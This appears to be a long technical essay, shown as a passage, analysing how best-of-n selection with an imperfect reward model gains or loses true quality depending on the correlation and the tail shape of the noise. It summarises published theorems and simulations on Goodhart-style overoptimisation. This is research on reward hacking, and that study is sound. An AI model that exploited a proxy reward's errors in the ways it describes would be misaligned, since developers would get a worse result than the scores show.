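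Gao and colleagues use the identity to interpret the fitted curves. Gold and proxy scores both rose at first roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and the researchers suggest that the difference between the two slopes measures how much selection is going into noise. Under joint normality the gold and proxy slopes are roughly proportional to ρσ_G and σ_P, so their difference depends on the units of the proxy. The researchers had already rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs of answers. This pushes a score towards calibration, and a calibrated score has no gap in the jointly normal model. They also standardised the gold scores separately, which makes it hard to say what gap to expect. I would not read the difference in slopes as a clean measure of anything without also knowing the correlation.

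### How much the winner's quality varies

The gold gain is an average, and individual winners scatter widely around it. The winner's gold reward has two sources of variation, the highest proxy score and the remainder e, and they are independent. So its variance is

σ_G²·(1 − ρ² + ρ²·s_n²),

where s_n is the standard deviation of the largest of n standard normal draws. In the running example the standard deviation of the winner's gold reward is 0.90 at n = 4, 0.86 at n = 16 and 0.83 at n = 1,000. It can never go below 0.8, because selection on the proxy doesn't touch e. David and Galambos proved in 1974 that the companion's distribution approaches a normal one with exactly this leftover spread.

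At n = 16, the winner's gold reward is 1.06 ± 0.86. About 11% of winners are worse than the model's average answer, and one more answer drawn at random would be better than the winner about 21% of the time. At n = 1,000, these two probabilities fall to about 1% and 7%. As n grows, the winner's proxy score becomes steadily more predictable but its gold reward hardly does, which a developer who watches only the proxy scores could easily miss.

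### A better scorer or more samples

Because the gold gain is ρσ_G·a_n, a better scorer and a larger n can substitute for each other, on very unequal terms. For large n, a_n is close to √(2 log n), so a scorer with correlation 0.6 matches one with correlation 0.9 when

0.6·√(log n′) = 0.9·√(log n), or log n′ = 2.25·log n.

To match best-of-n with the better scorer, the weaker scorer needs about n^2.25 samples in the limit of large n. In general, the exponent in this limit is the square of the ratio of the better scorer's correlation to the weaker one's. The exponent is smaller at ordinary n. Matching best-of-16 takes about 150 samples (16^1.8), and matching best-of-1,000 takes about a million (1,000^2).

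Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 requires cutting the standard deviation of the noise from 1.33 to 0.48, which reduces the variance by a factor of 7.6. Averaging the scores of eight reward models would achieve this if their errors were independent. That assumption is probably optimistic, since Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason for caution about their own synthetic set-up.

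If gold can be measured for a few answers, say by asking an expert, a cheaper improvement is to have the proxy pick a shortlist and the expert pick the best answer on it. In the running example with 16 answers, a shortlist of four raises the expected gold gain from 1.06 to about 1.6, or from 60% to about 90% of what a perfect scorer would get. Scaria describes work by Yeo and David (1984) on how long the shortlist must be to include the best candidates when the proxy is cheap to measure and the true value is expensive.

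### Why the gold curve never peaks

The gold gain is ρσ_G·a_n, and a_n rises with every extra sample, so the gold curve rises without limit if ρ is positive and stays flat if ρ is zero. If ρ is negative, the curve falls from the first extra sample, and n = 1 is the best choice. The curve therefore never rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues drew this conclusion from their identity and noted that their measured gold scores did peak, so at least one assumption behind the identity must fail for real reward models.

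Averaging over prompts does not create a peak either, as long as rewards are jointly normal for each prompt. Each prompt's curve is a_n times its own ρσ_G, so the average curve is a_n times the average of ρσ_G. If the proxy is good on most prompts and harmful on a few, the harmful prompts lower the curve without changing its shape.

For a single prompt, the result also holds after any increasing rescaling of either reward. Rescaling the proxy doesn't change the ranking. Among answers with proxy score p, the gold reward is normal with mean μ_G + ρ(σ_G/σ_P)(p − μ_P) and a variance that doesn't depend on p. If ρ is positive, raising p shifts this distribution to the right, which raises the average of any increasing function of the gold reward. The calibration curve of the rescaled gold reward therefore never falls, so the best-of-n curve never falls either.

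This covers many rewards whose distributions are far from normal. For example, the gold reward could be 1 if some underlying normal quality exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, which is a plausible model of a question with a right answer. If the threshold is the average quality in the running example, a single answer is right half the time, best-of-16 about 89% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 99%.

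Rescaling and averaging over prompts together can produce a peak, though. Suppose that on half the prompts the model is right 50% of the time and the proxy's correlation with the underlying quality is 0.9. On the other half the model is right 90% of the time and the correlation is −0.3. A single answer is right 70% of the time across all prompts. Best-of-10 raises this to about 89%, because the first group improves quickly. After that the first group has almost nothing left to gain while the second keeps getting worse, and best-of-1,000 is right only about 81% of the time. A peak in accuracy over a whole benchmark therefore doesn't by itself show that the proxy fails at high scores on any particular prompt.

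The best-of-n gold gain can peak and then fall even when the proxy and gold rewards are each normally distributed, so checking their histograms separately is not enough to rule out a peak. Suppose the proxy is standard normal, and gold equals the proxy when the proxy lies between −2.5 and 2.5 and minus the proxy otherwise. Gold is then also standard normal, and its correlation with the proxy is 0.80, higher than in the running example. Yet the gold gain peaks at about 1.2 near n = 15, is negative by n = 100, and keeps falling without limit. The two rewards are not jointly normal, but this is visible only in the roughly 1.2% of answers whose proxy scores fall outside −2.5 to 2.5.

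### The top-scoring answer is rarely the best one

When the correlation is positive but imperfect, the expected quality of the winner keeps rising as n grows, while the chance that it is the best of the n answers goes to zero. Gregory Lewis gave this pattern its usual name, "the tails come apart". *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* illustrates it with basketball, where height helps but the tallest player is not the best.

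To see how fast the chance falls, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means. An answer that is top on both must score around t = √(2 log n) on both. The joint normal density at the point (t, t) is proportional to e^(−t²/(1+ρ)), which is n^(−2/(1+ρ)) for this t. Any of the n answers could be the one, so the chance is of order

n · n^(−2/(1+ρ)) = n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)),

apart from factors that are powers of log n. With no correlation this is 1/n, as it should be. With a correlation of 0.6 it is n^(−1/4), so multiplying the number of samples by 16 roughly halves the chance. With 0.9 it is n^(−1/19), which falls so slowly that the effect hardly matters at ordinary n.

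For two answers the exact chance is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 70% in the running example. At n = 1,000 it is roughly 8%.

The winner is usually still a good answer. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, studied where the companion of an order statistic ranks among the others, and tabulated its expected rank for jointly normal variables. For large n there is a simple formula. An answer at proxy quantile λ has a proxy score of z = Φ⁻¹(λ) standard deviations, so its gold reward is ρz plus a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². It beats a random answer if that exceeds a standard normal draw, and the difference has variance 2 − ρ². It therefore beats a fraction

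Φ(ρz/√(2 − ρ²))

of the others on average. David and colleagues found that this kind of large-sample result needs only small corrections even for modest n. For the top of 16 answers, λ is 16/17 (the average quantile of the highest of 16) and the formula gives 0.77, which puts the winner about fourth out of 16 in true quality. At n = 1,000 a direct calculation puts it about 67th on average. It is further from the top in rank but higher in quality, since the 67th best of 1,000 is much better than the fourth best of 16.

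The average gap in quality between the winner and the best answer in the pool also widens as n grows. It is (1 − ρ)σ_G·a_n, which is 0.71 at n = 16 and 1.30 at n = 1,000. A developer might reasonably care both about this gap and about the fact that extra samples still improve the winner's average quality.

### Where the correlation comes from in a linear reward model

So far we have taken ρ as given, but a simple model of how reward models work shows what determines it. Many reward models apply a single linear layer to the features that a language model computes for an answer, so the score is a weighted sum of those features. Yu and colleagues analyse the case where an answer is a vector y of normally distributed features, the true reward is θ*·y and the learned reward is θ̂·y, with weight vectors θ* and θ̂. Two weighted sums of the same normal features are jointly normal, so the results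 above apply.

If the features are independent with equal variance, the correlation of the two rewards is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and 0.9 to about 26 degrees. If the features have different variances or are correlated, the same holds after a change of coordinates that makes them independent with equal variance. Only the direction of θ̂ matters, because changing its length rescales the scores without changing which candidate is selected.

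Yu and colleagues assume that the learned weights are right on the features that matter and that the learned model also puts weight on features that the true reward ignores. Let r be the standard deviation of the score that comes from the ignored features, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward. They show that best-of-n falls short of the best available answer by

(1 − 1/√(1 + r²))·σ_G·a_n

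on average. The correlation here is 1/√(1 + r²), so this is the gap (1 − ρ)σ_G·a_n again. The running example is the case of two independent features with variance 1, where the true weights are (1, 0) and the learned weights are (1, 4/3). The second feature might be something like a confident tone. It contributes noise with a standard deviation of 4/3, and the correlation is 0.6.

The proof needs the ignored features to be uncorrelated with the ones that matter, but the paper doesn't state this assumption. Without it, the result can change a good deal. With the same weights and a correlation c between the two features, the covariance of learned and true reward is 1 + 4c/3. If c is 0.5, so that good answers also tend to sound confident, ρ rises to 0.82. If c is −0.75, ρ is zero and best-of-n gains nothing. If c is below −0.75, best-of-n makes answers worse from the second sample on, even though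 the learned model has the right weight on the only feature that matters.

The paper uses this model to justify subtracting a penalty from each answer's score according to how much of the answer lies in the ignored directions. In the two-feature example with independent features, the penalty is 4/3 times the absolute size of the second feature. The penalised score equals the true reward for the half of answers where that feature is positive, and is lower for the rest. The winner is therefore at least as good as the best answer in the half where the feature is positive. With 1,000 samples, that half contains about 500 answers, so the expected gold gain is at least about 3.0, compared with 1.94 for plain best-of-n and 3.24 for a perfect scorer. Yu and colleagues prove in general that the penalised method's shortfall stays below a constant as n grows, while the shortfall of plain best-of-n keeps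 growing like √(log n).

The example assumes we know which feature to distrust, in which case we could set its weight to zero. In practice the researchers estimate the penalty with a second network, trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, expecting it to predict badly on unusual ones. Their experiments with it address a different failure from the one in their proof. In the linear model, plain best-of-n achieves lower quality than it could, but quality never falls as n grows, whereas their measured accuracy curves rise and then fall.

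## Independent noise with light tails: steady gain or a plateau

In the jointly normal case, the gold gain is a constant fraction of the proxy gain and has no upper limit. Both properties depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If the noise is independent of gold but has thinner tails than a normal distribution, almost all of the proxy gain added at large n is real. If the independent noise has exponential tails, which still count as light, the gold gain reaches a ceiling.

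### Two explanations of a high score

Suppose an answer scores 5 in the running example, where the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4/3. Its gold reward could be very high, its error could be very large, or both could be moderately high. We can compare these explanations by how far each value's log-density lies below the peak of its distribution, in nats. This drop is g²/2 for a gold reward of g and z²/(2·16/9) for normal noise of z.

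| Gold | Noise | Cost of the gold | Cost of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

A mix of gold and noise is the most likely explanation, about 13 times as likely as an error of 5 on an average answer. At the most likely split, a small increase in gold would reduce the log probability by as much as the same increase in noise. For two normal distributions, each reduction is proportional to the amount already there, so gold and noise grow in proportion as the score rises, and gold makes up 36% of any score.

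Laplace noise with the same variance has scale b = 0.943, so its log density falls by 1/b = 1.06 nats for each extra unit of error, however large the error already is. The log density of gold falls more slowly than that up to a gold reward of 1.06, and faster beyond it. The most likely split of a score of 5 is therefore 1.06 of gold and 3.94 of noise. For a score of 50, it is 1.06 of gold and 48.94 of noise.

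The real gain from selection depends on c(z), the rate at which the log-density of the noise falls at z. For normal noise c(z) is z/σ_Z², and for Laplace noise it is 1/b at every positive z. Gui and colleagues show that for a bounded gold reward, the limit of c(z) for large z determines the expected gold reward of the highest-scoring answers. When answers are simply right or wrong, the result likewise depends on how the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers compare. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) builds its theory of best-of-n on that comparison.

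### When expected gold can never fall

Gui and colleagues prove that the expected gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises, whatever the distribution of gold, if and only if the noise is log-concave. With log-concave noise, the earlier result on calibration curves therefore implies that an extra sample never lowers the expected gold reward of best-of-n.

Raising the score from s to s + d multiplies the weight on each gold level g by p(s + d − g)/p(s − g), where p is the noise density. If log p is concave, this factor rises with g, so weight shifts from low gold levels to high ones. This raises the average of gold and of any increasing function of gold.

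The other direction needs only two gold levels, low and high. The log-odds of high gold at score s are the prior log-odds plus log p(s − high) − log p(s − low). If these log-odds never fall as s rises, whatever the gap between the two levels, then log p must be concave. So if the noise is not log-concave, some two-valued gold reward has an expected value that falls somewhere as the score rises.

An example is the light-tailed noise from the first section, an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1. Suppose answers are right half the time, with gold 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An answer scoring 0 is right 86% of the time, but one scoring 1 only 14% of the time. To score 1, a right answer needs no error and a wrong one needs an error of 1, which is likelier because it is closer to the peak at +3. The chance of being right then rises to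 38% at a score of 3 and 82% at a score of 5. The fall from 86% to 14% is near the median score, so it has little effect on best-of-n beyond the first few samples.

The condition guarantees a rising curve for every distribution of gold, so noise that fails it can still be harmless for a particular one.

The slope of the curve has an exact formula:

slope of E[G | P = s] = −Cov(G, c(s − G) | P = s),

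where the covariance is taken over answers that score s. A small rise in the score changes the weight on gold level g at the relative rate −c(s − g), and the derivative of a weighted average is the covariance of the values with the relative changes in their weights. For log-concave noise, c rises with the size of the error, so c(s − g) falls as g rises. The covariance is then negative or zero, and the slope is never negative.

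For normal noise c is a straight line, and the formula becomes

slope = Var(G | P = s)/Var(Z).

In the running example this is 0.64/1.78 = 0.36, as before. The formula also holds when gold is not normal. If each answer is either right or wrong, and a fraction q of the answers with a given score are right, the variance at that score is q(1 − q). Each extra point of score then helps most when q is one half, and very little once nearly all the answers are right.

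### From bounded noise to Laplace noise

The table gives the gold gain in the running example for three shapes of noise. All three have a standard deviation of 4/3, so the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.6 in every case.

| n | Uniform noise | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 2.51 |
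| 1,000 | 2.73 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.37 | 2.31 | 1.06 | 3.85 |

At n = 4 the shape of the noise hardly matters, and Laplace noise does slightly better than the other two because most of its errors are smaller than those of normal noise with the same variance. By n = 100 the gold gain under uniform noise is almost twice that under Laplace noise. A developer who knows only the correlation could predict the result of best-of-4 quite well, but not that of best-of-1,000.

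Bounded noise is the most favourable case. Uniform noise with this variance lies between −2.31 and 2.31, so the winner's gold reward is never more than 2.31 below its score. At n = 1,000 the winner's noise averages 1.97, and more samples can raise that average by at most 0.34. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the proxy score by 0.70 and gold by 0.64, so over 90% of the further gain is real, compared with 36% under normal noise.

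To see what lies between bounded and Laplace noise, let gold and noise both have densities proportional to exp(−|x/scale|^a), with a above 1. A larger a means thinner tails, and a = 2 is the normal distribution. Call the two scales k_G and k_Z. Gold and noise have the same shape, so the ratio of the scales is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ_Z/σ_G. A gold reward of g and noise of z together cost (g/k_G)^a + (z/k_Z)^a. For a fixed total g + z, the cheapest split makes the marginal costs equal:

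g^(a−1)/k_G^a = z^(a−1)/k_Z^a, so z/g = (σ_Z/σ_G)^(a/(a−1)).

At very high scores, the share of the score that is gold therefore tends to

1/(1 + (σ_Z/σ_G)^(a/(a−1))).

At a = 2 this is σ_G²/(σ_G² + σ_Z²), which is ρ². For the running example's ratio of 4/3:

| a | Limiting share that is gold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 41% |
| 2 (normal) | 36% |
| 1.5 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 15% |
| 1.1 | 4% |

As a approaches 1, nearly all of the score comes from whichever of gold and noise has the larger scale. With the ratio reversed, so that gold has the larger scale, gold's share at a = 1.1 is 96%.

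If gold is normal and only the noise has the other shape, gold's share of the proxy gain tends to 1 for a above 2 and to 0 for a below 2. For a between 1 and 2, gold keeps rising without limit even though its share tends to 0. In the most likely split of a high score between gold and noise, gold grows in proportion to the slope of the noise's negative log density, which is proportional to the score raised to the power a − 1. The gold gain therefore grows in proportion to (log n)^(1 − 1/a), which at a = 1.5 is the cube root of log n. At a = 1 the exponent is zero, so the gold gain levels off.

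### The ceiling under Laplace noise

The splits so far are the likeliest ones, and best-of-n depends on the average. For normal gold there is a short exact argument about the average. The density of P is the density of G smeared out by the noise, or equally the density of the noise smeared out by G. Its slope at s can therefore come from differentiating either one. Dividing both versions by the density of P shows that, among answers scoring s, the average marginal cost of gold equals the average marginal cost of noise. Standard normal gold has marginal cost g, so

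E[G | P = s] = E[c(Z) | P = s].

For Laplace noise, c is never more than 1/b, so expected gold at any score is below 1/b. It approaches 1/b as the score rises and a positive error becomes certain. In the running example, this ceiling is 1.06 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-64 reaches 99% of it. With normal noise of the same variance, expected gold reaches the same level at about n = 16 and keeps rising.

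You can't tell from the proxy scores that the gain has stopped. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the winning score from about 6.9 to 9.1, a bigger rise than under normal noise, and all of the increase is noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Laplace noise is log-concave, so expected gold can't fall and only the weak form applies.

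In terms of the correlation ρ, the ceiling on the gold gain is √2·σ_G·ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.92σ_G for a scorer with ρ = 0.9 and 1.06σ_G for one with ρ = 0.6. A weaker scorer can always match a stronger one by using more samples if the noise is normal, but under Laplace noise it can't once the stronger scorer's gain passes the weaker one's ceiling.

Gui and colleagues give a general formula for the plateau when the gold reward isn't normal. The plateau is the average gold reward after multiplying the probability of each gold level g by e^(g/b) and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Logistic noise also has exponential tails and produces the same kind of plateau. In their simulations with a bounded gold reward and Laplace noise, none of the six correlations tested produced a statistically supported decline up to n = 512.

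### Light tails alone are not enough

Kwa and colleagues give a condition under which gold rises without limit. In their Theorem 6, gold and noise are independent, gold has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the noise satisfies

P(Z > t + 1)/P(Z > t) → 0 as t grows.

The expected gold reward of answers whose proxy score is at least t then grows without limit as t rises.

The proof compares answers with gold below some level c to answers with gold above c + 1. To reach a score of t, an answer in the lower group needs noise above t − c, while noise above t − c − 1 is enough for one in the higher group. By the hypothesis, noise above t − c is vanishingly rare compared with noise above t − c − 1 when t is large, so almost all answers scoring above t have gold of at least c. The rest can't lower the average much, because selecting for a high score never lowers the average gold within the lower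 group. Since c was arbitrary, the average gold grows without bound as t grows.

The theorem assumes a fixed threshold, but it carries over to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all possible answers that score higher, so best-of-n is threshold selection with the runner-up's score as the threshold. That threshold rises without limit as n grows. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with normal noise and a gold reward twice as spread out as the noise, and the gold reward of the selected answer rose throughout that range.

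Normal noise satisfies the hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 4/3, the ratio is 0.038 at t = 5 and 0.0025 at t = 10. For Laplace noise the ratio is e^(−1/b) at every positive t, which is 0.35 in the running example, so the hypothesis fails. Yet Laplace noise is light-tailed by the paper's own definition, so light tails do not guarantee unlimited gain. The noise has to fall faster than every exponential, and without large jumps. (If the noise takes only widely spaced values, its tail is flat between them and the ratio there is 1.)

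I think the distinction also affects the paper's Theorem 4, which covers training the model on the proxy with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence. The theorem assumes only that gold and noise are both light-tailed and that gold is unbounded, and it claims that expected gold grows without limit as β goes to zero. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(P/β). When gold and noise are independent, this reweights them separately, so standard normal gold averages 1/β. But the policy exists only if the average of e^(Z/β) is finite, which for Laplace noise requires β to be larger than b. Average gold therefore stays below 1/b, the same ceiling as for best-of-n. The claim avoids this problem if the noise's tail falls faster than every exponential.

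### How fast gold approaches its limit when it is bounded

For a gold reward with a maximum, such as correctness, Gui and colleagues work out how quickly V(n) approaches its limit under each kind of noise.

With exponential noise tails, the expected gold reward of best-of-n approaches its plateau geometrically in n. Suppose the noise density is exactly exponential beyond some point t₀. Then all answers that score above t₀ plus the maximum gold reward have the same expected gold reward, which is the plateau value. The selected answer falls below this threshold only if all n answers do, so the gap to the plateau is at most Fⁿ times the range of the gold reward, where F is the chance that a single answer falls below the threshold.

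If the model answers a question correctly half the time and correctness has a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy, the noise has a standard deviation of 2/3. If the noise is Laplace, its tail multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/b), or about 8.3, so accuracy plateaus at 89.3%. F is 0.72 here, so best-of-16 is within 0.6 percentage points of the plateau.

With normal noise, accuracy tends to 100% as n grows, and the error rate is roughly exp(−√(2 log n)/σ_Z). That rate falls more slowly than any negative power of n, although it can still fall quickly in practice. In the example, best-of-16 is right 94.9% of the time and best-of-1,000 is right 99.6% of the time.

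If gold varies continuously up to its maximum, the approach under normal noise is much slower. When the density of gold near the maximum is proportional to (maximum − g)^k, the remaining distance is about

(k + 1)·σ_Z/√(2 log n).

For uniformly distributed gold, k is 0. When k is larger, answers near the maximum are rarer and the distance is larger. Halving the distance requires raising n to the fourth power, so a developer using 100 samples would need about 100 million. Halving the standard deviation of the noise would also halve the distance, with no extra samples.

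## Independent noise with heavy tails: the gain is lost as n grows

Under Laplace noise, each extra unit of error lowers the log-probability by the same amount, and the gold gain levels off as n grows. Under heavy-tailed noise, each extra unit lowers it by less than the one before, so the gold gain rises at first and then falls back towards zero. With a large enough n, the selected answer is almost no better than a random one.

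### One huge error explains the top score

Suppose the noise in the running example follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the usual standard deviation of 4/3. An error of z then costs 2·log(1 + 9z²/16) nats relative to the most likely error. Here are three explanations of an answer that scores 10:

| Gold | Noise | Cost of the gold | Cost of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
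| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 17.9 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The most likely explanation for a very high score is an ordinary answer with a very large error. If the score rises to 20 and noise accounts for all of it, the total negative log-density rises by only 2.8 nats. An even split between gold and noise is much less likely, because a second large value adds far more to that total than making the first one larger. Kwa and colleagues cite the general fact that when the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is large, usually only one of them is extreme.

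We can put numbers on this with an identity from the light-tailed case. For standard normal gold, the expected gold reward at a given score equals the average of c(Z) over answers with that score, where c(z) is the rate at which the log-density of the noise falls. Here

c(z) = 4z/(16/9 + z²),

which rises to 1.5 at z = 4/3 and then falls, roughly as 4/z. Expected gold therefore never exceeds 1.5 at any score. Numerically it peaks at about 1.2, for scores a little above 3. Far out, almost all of the score is noise, so expected gold is about 4 divided by the score, or 0.41 at a score of 10 and 0.08 at a score of 50.

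### Theorem 5 and its proof

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result as their Theorem 5. Gold and noise are independent, and the theorem has three further conditions:

1. Gold has a finite mean.
2. The noise is subexponential. This means that the chance that two independent noise draws add up to more than x, divided by the chance that a single draw exceeds x, tends to 2 as x grows. In other words, a large sum comes from one large draw, and either draw can be the large one.
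3. Gold's tail is lighter than the noise's by more than a linear factor. For some p above 1, t^p·P(G > t)/P(Z > t) tends to 0.

Then the expected gold reward of answers scoring at least t approaches the average gold reward as t grows. Being subexponential is a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Power-law noise, log-normal noise and noise whose tail falls like exp(−x^a) with a below 1 are all subexponential.

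The proof compares the gold distribution of high-scoring answers with that of all answers. Among answers that score above t, the weight on gold level g changes by the factor P(Z > t − g)/P(Z > t), which is 1 at g = 0. The researchers choose a boundary h that grows with t, but slowly enough that the noise tail hardly changes over a distance h around t. They then split the gold levels into four regions:

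| Gold level | Effect on expected gold |
|---|---|
| Below −h | Almost none. Such answers are rare to begin with, and they need even more noise than the others to pass. |
| −h to h | The factor is close to 1 throughout, so gold keeps its original distribution here. |
| h to t − h | Almost none. Gold and noise both have to be fairly large, which is so unlikely that even a gold reward close to t adds nothing in the limit. |
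| Above t − h | Almost none. Gold can reach the threshold nearly alone, but by condition 3 this is rarer than a large error by more than a factor of t, and the gold reward involved is only of order t. |

Only the second region matters in the limit, and there the selected answers look like unselected ones.

The theorem describes selection by a threshold. It carries over to best-of-n as in the light-tailed case, with the runner-up's score as the threshold.

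### Never worse than random, and a finite best n

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier write-up of the proof, adds a short argument that independent noise cannot make selection worse than random. Fix the noise at some value z. An answer then passes the threshold t if its gold reward is at least t − z, and keeping only such answers cannot lower average gold. This holds for every z, so it holds on average. The same argument applies to best-of-n, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. "Catastrophic" in these titles therefore means only that selection loses its whole gain.

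Some finite n must also be best, because the gain is lost as n grows but is positive at n = 2. Under independent noise, best-of-2 beats a random answer whenever answers differ in quality. Take two answers whose gold rewards differ by d. Their two errors are equally likely to occur in either order. If the errors differ by less than d, the better answer wins in both orders, and if they differ by more, it wins in only one. Two independent errors always have some chance of differing by less than d, so the better answer wins more than half the time.

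So the best-of-n curve starts above the random level and approaches it again as n grows. Beyond some n, the gain stays below that of best-of-2, so the maximum is at one of finitely many smaller n. Gui and colleagues state the result for any proxy, including one whose noise depends on gold. If the calibration curve returns to the average gold reward at the highest proxy scores, and some n beats random selection, then a finite n is best.

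### How fast the gain disappears

Gui and colleagues derive the speed of the return for noise with a power-law tail, where the chance of an error above t falls like 1/t^ν. (For Student-t noise, ν is the number of degrees of freedom.) If gold is bounded, then for large n

V(n) − E[G] ≈ (ν + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/ν)·Var(G)/s_n,

where s_n is the error that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/n, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

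For large errors, c(z) is about (ν + 1)/z, so at a high score s the weight on each gold level g changes by a factor of about e^((ν+1)g/s). When s is large, this slightly favours higher gold and raises the average gold by Var(G)(ν + 1)/s. The winning score varies around s_n, and averaging 1/s over that variation gives Γ(1 + 1/ν)/s_n. Since s_n grows like n^(1/ν), the remaining gain shrinks like n^(−1/ν).

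In the running example, ν = 3 and gold is normal, so it is unbounded, but its tail is thin enough to give the same leading term. The constant is 4·Γ(4/3), or 3.57, and s_n is 7.86 at n = 1,000 and about 80 at n = 1,000,000. The table compares the formula with the exact gain from numerical integration and with the gains under the two light-tailed kinds of noise.

| n | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise, exact | Student-t noise, formula |
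|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 1.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.92 | 1.06 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The exact gain peaks at 1.08 near n = 28 and falls to 0.39, the same as best-of-2, by about n = 1,650. Once the decline is under way, the gain halves each time n grows about eightfold. The average winning score keeps rising, from about 11 at n = 1,000 to about 108 at n = 1,000,000.

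At n = 4, Student-t noise gives the largest gain of the three, and at n = 16 its gain matches that of normal noise. A developer who tested this reward model only up to n = 16 would have no reason to suspect that the gain is lost at larger n.

In this example, the formula is useless at small n and still 7% too high at n = 100. Gui and colleagues checked it for answers that are right half the time, with noise that also has 3 degrees of freedom. The exact gain was 81% of the formula's value at n = 100, 95% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 10,000.

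When the noise has a tail like exp(−x^a) with a below 1, the gain also shrinks to zero as n grows, but much more slowly. It eventually falls in proportion to (log n)^(1 − 1/a), the same expression that gave unlimited growth when a was above 1. For a = 1/2 this is 1/log n, so halving the gain requires squaring the number of samples.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) seems to reach a more optimistic conclusion about such tails. It bounds the expected reward of best-of-n by a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ) when the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), and concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour, unlike training with a KL penalty. The contrast with training is fair. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed rewards a policy can reach any expected proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close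 to the original model in KL divergence, by putting a tiny probability on answers with extreme proxy rewards. Best-of-n cannot do that, because its proxy reward grows only slowly with n. But the bound applies to the score used for selection, so it doesn't show that any of the gold gain survives, and with independent noise of this kind none does as n goes to infinity. The bound also doesn't cover power-law noise such as Student-t.

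### The simulation grid

Gui and colleagues tested the predictions on simulated rewards. In their main experiment, gold was uniformly distributed between −√3 and √3, with mean 0 and variance 1. They combined it with nine kinds of noise at six correlations between proxy and gold (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95). For each of the 54 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers and computed the gold reward of best-of-n for 18 values of n from 1 to 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear, using a 95% interval that accounted for picking the peak from the same data.

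| Noise | Result for n up to 512 |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises throughout at all six correlations |
| Laplace | No downturn at any correlation, mostly a plateau |
| Student-t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | Downturn at all six correlations |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | Borderline, with no statistically clear downturn |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | Rises throughout at all six correlations |
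| Noise multiplied by the gold reward | Rises throughout at all six correlations |

In total, 24 combinations turned down, 20 rose throughout, and 10 plateaued or were too close to call. The last kind of noise in the table depends on gold, so the theory for independent noise doesn't apply to it.

Student-t noise is always heavy-tailed, so with bounded gold every one of those curves must eventually turn down, including the ones for 30 degrees of freedom. The grid stops too early to show it. In theory, c(z) starts to fall once the error exceeds √ν times the scale of the distribution. If gold varies little compared with that, the peak comes at about the n for which one answer in n has an error that large. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues get n of about 4, 11 and 26, and exact calculations for answers that are right half the time give peaks at 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

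The same rule puts the turning point at about n = 40 for 6 degrees of freedom, 200 for 10 and 330,000 for 30. This fits the grid, where 10 degrees of freedom is the borderline case. A curve that turns at n = 200 falls only a little by n = 512, and one that turns at 330,000 looks like the curve for normal noise at any n that people use.

A higher correlation moves the peak to a larger n and makes the drop smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak moved from n = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to n = 32 at 0.95, and the drop from the peak to n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of gold. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was 0.018.

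The tail of the noise determines whether there is a peak, and the correlation affects where it is. A better reward model with the same kind of tail has smaller errors, so gold accounts for high scores up to a higher level. In the running example, gold varies about as much as the noise, which is why the peak is at n = 28 and not at 11. By the return formula, halving the noise doubles the gain that remains at any large n. With 3 degrees of freedom, this delays the decline by a factor of eight in n but does not prevent it.

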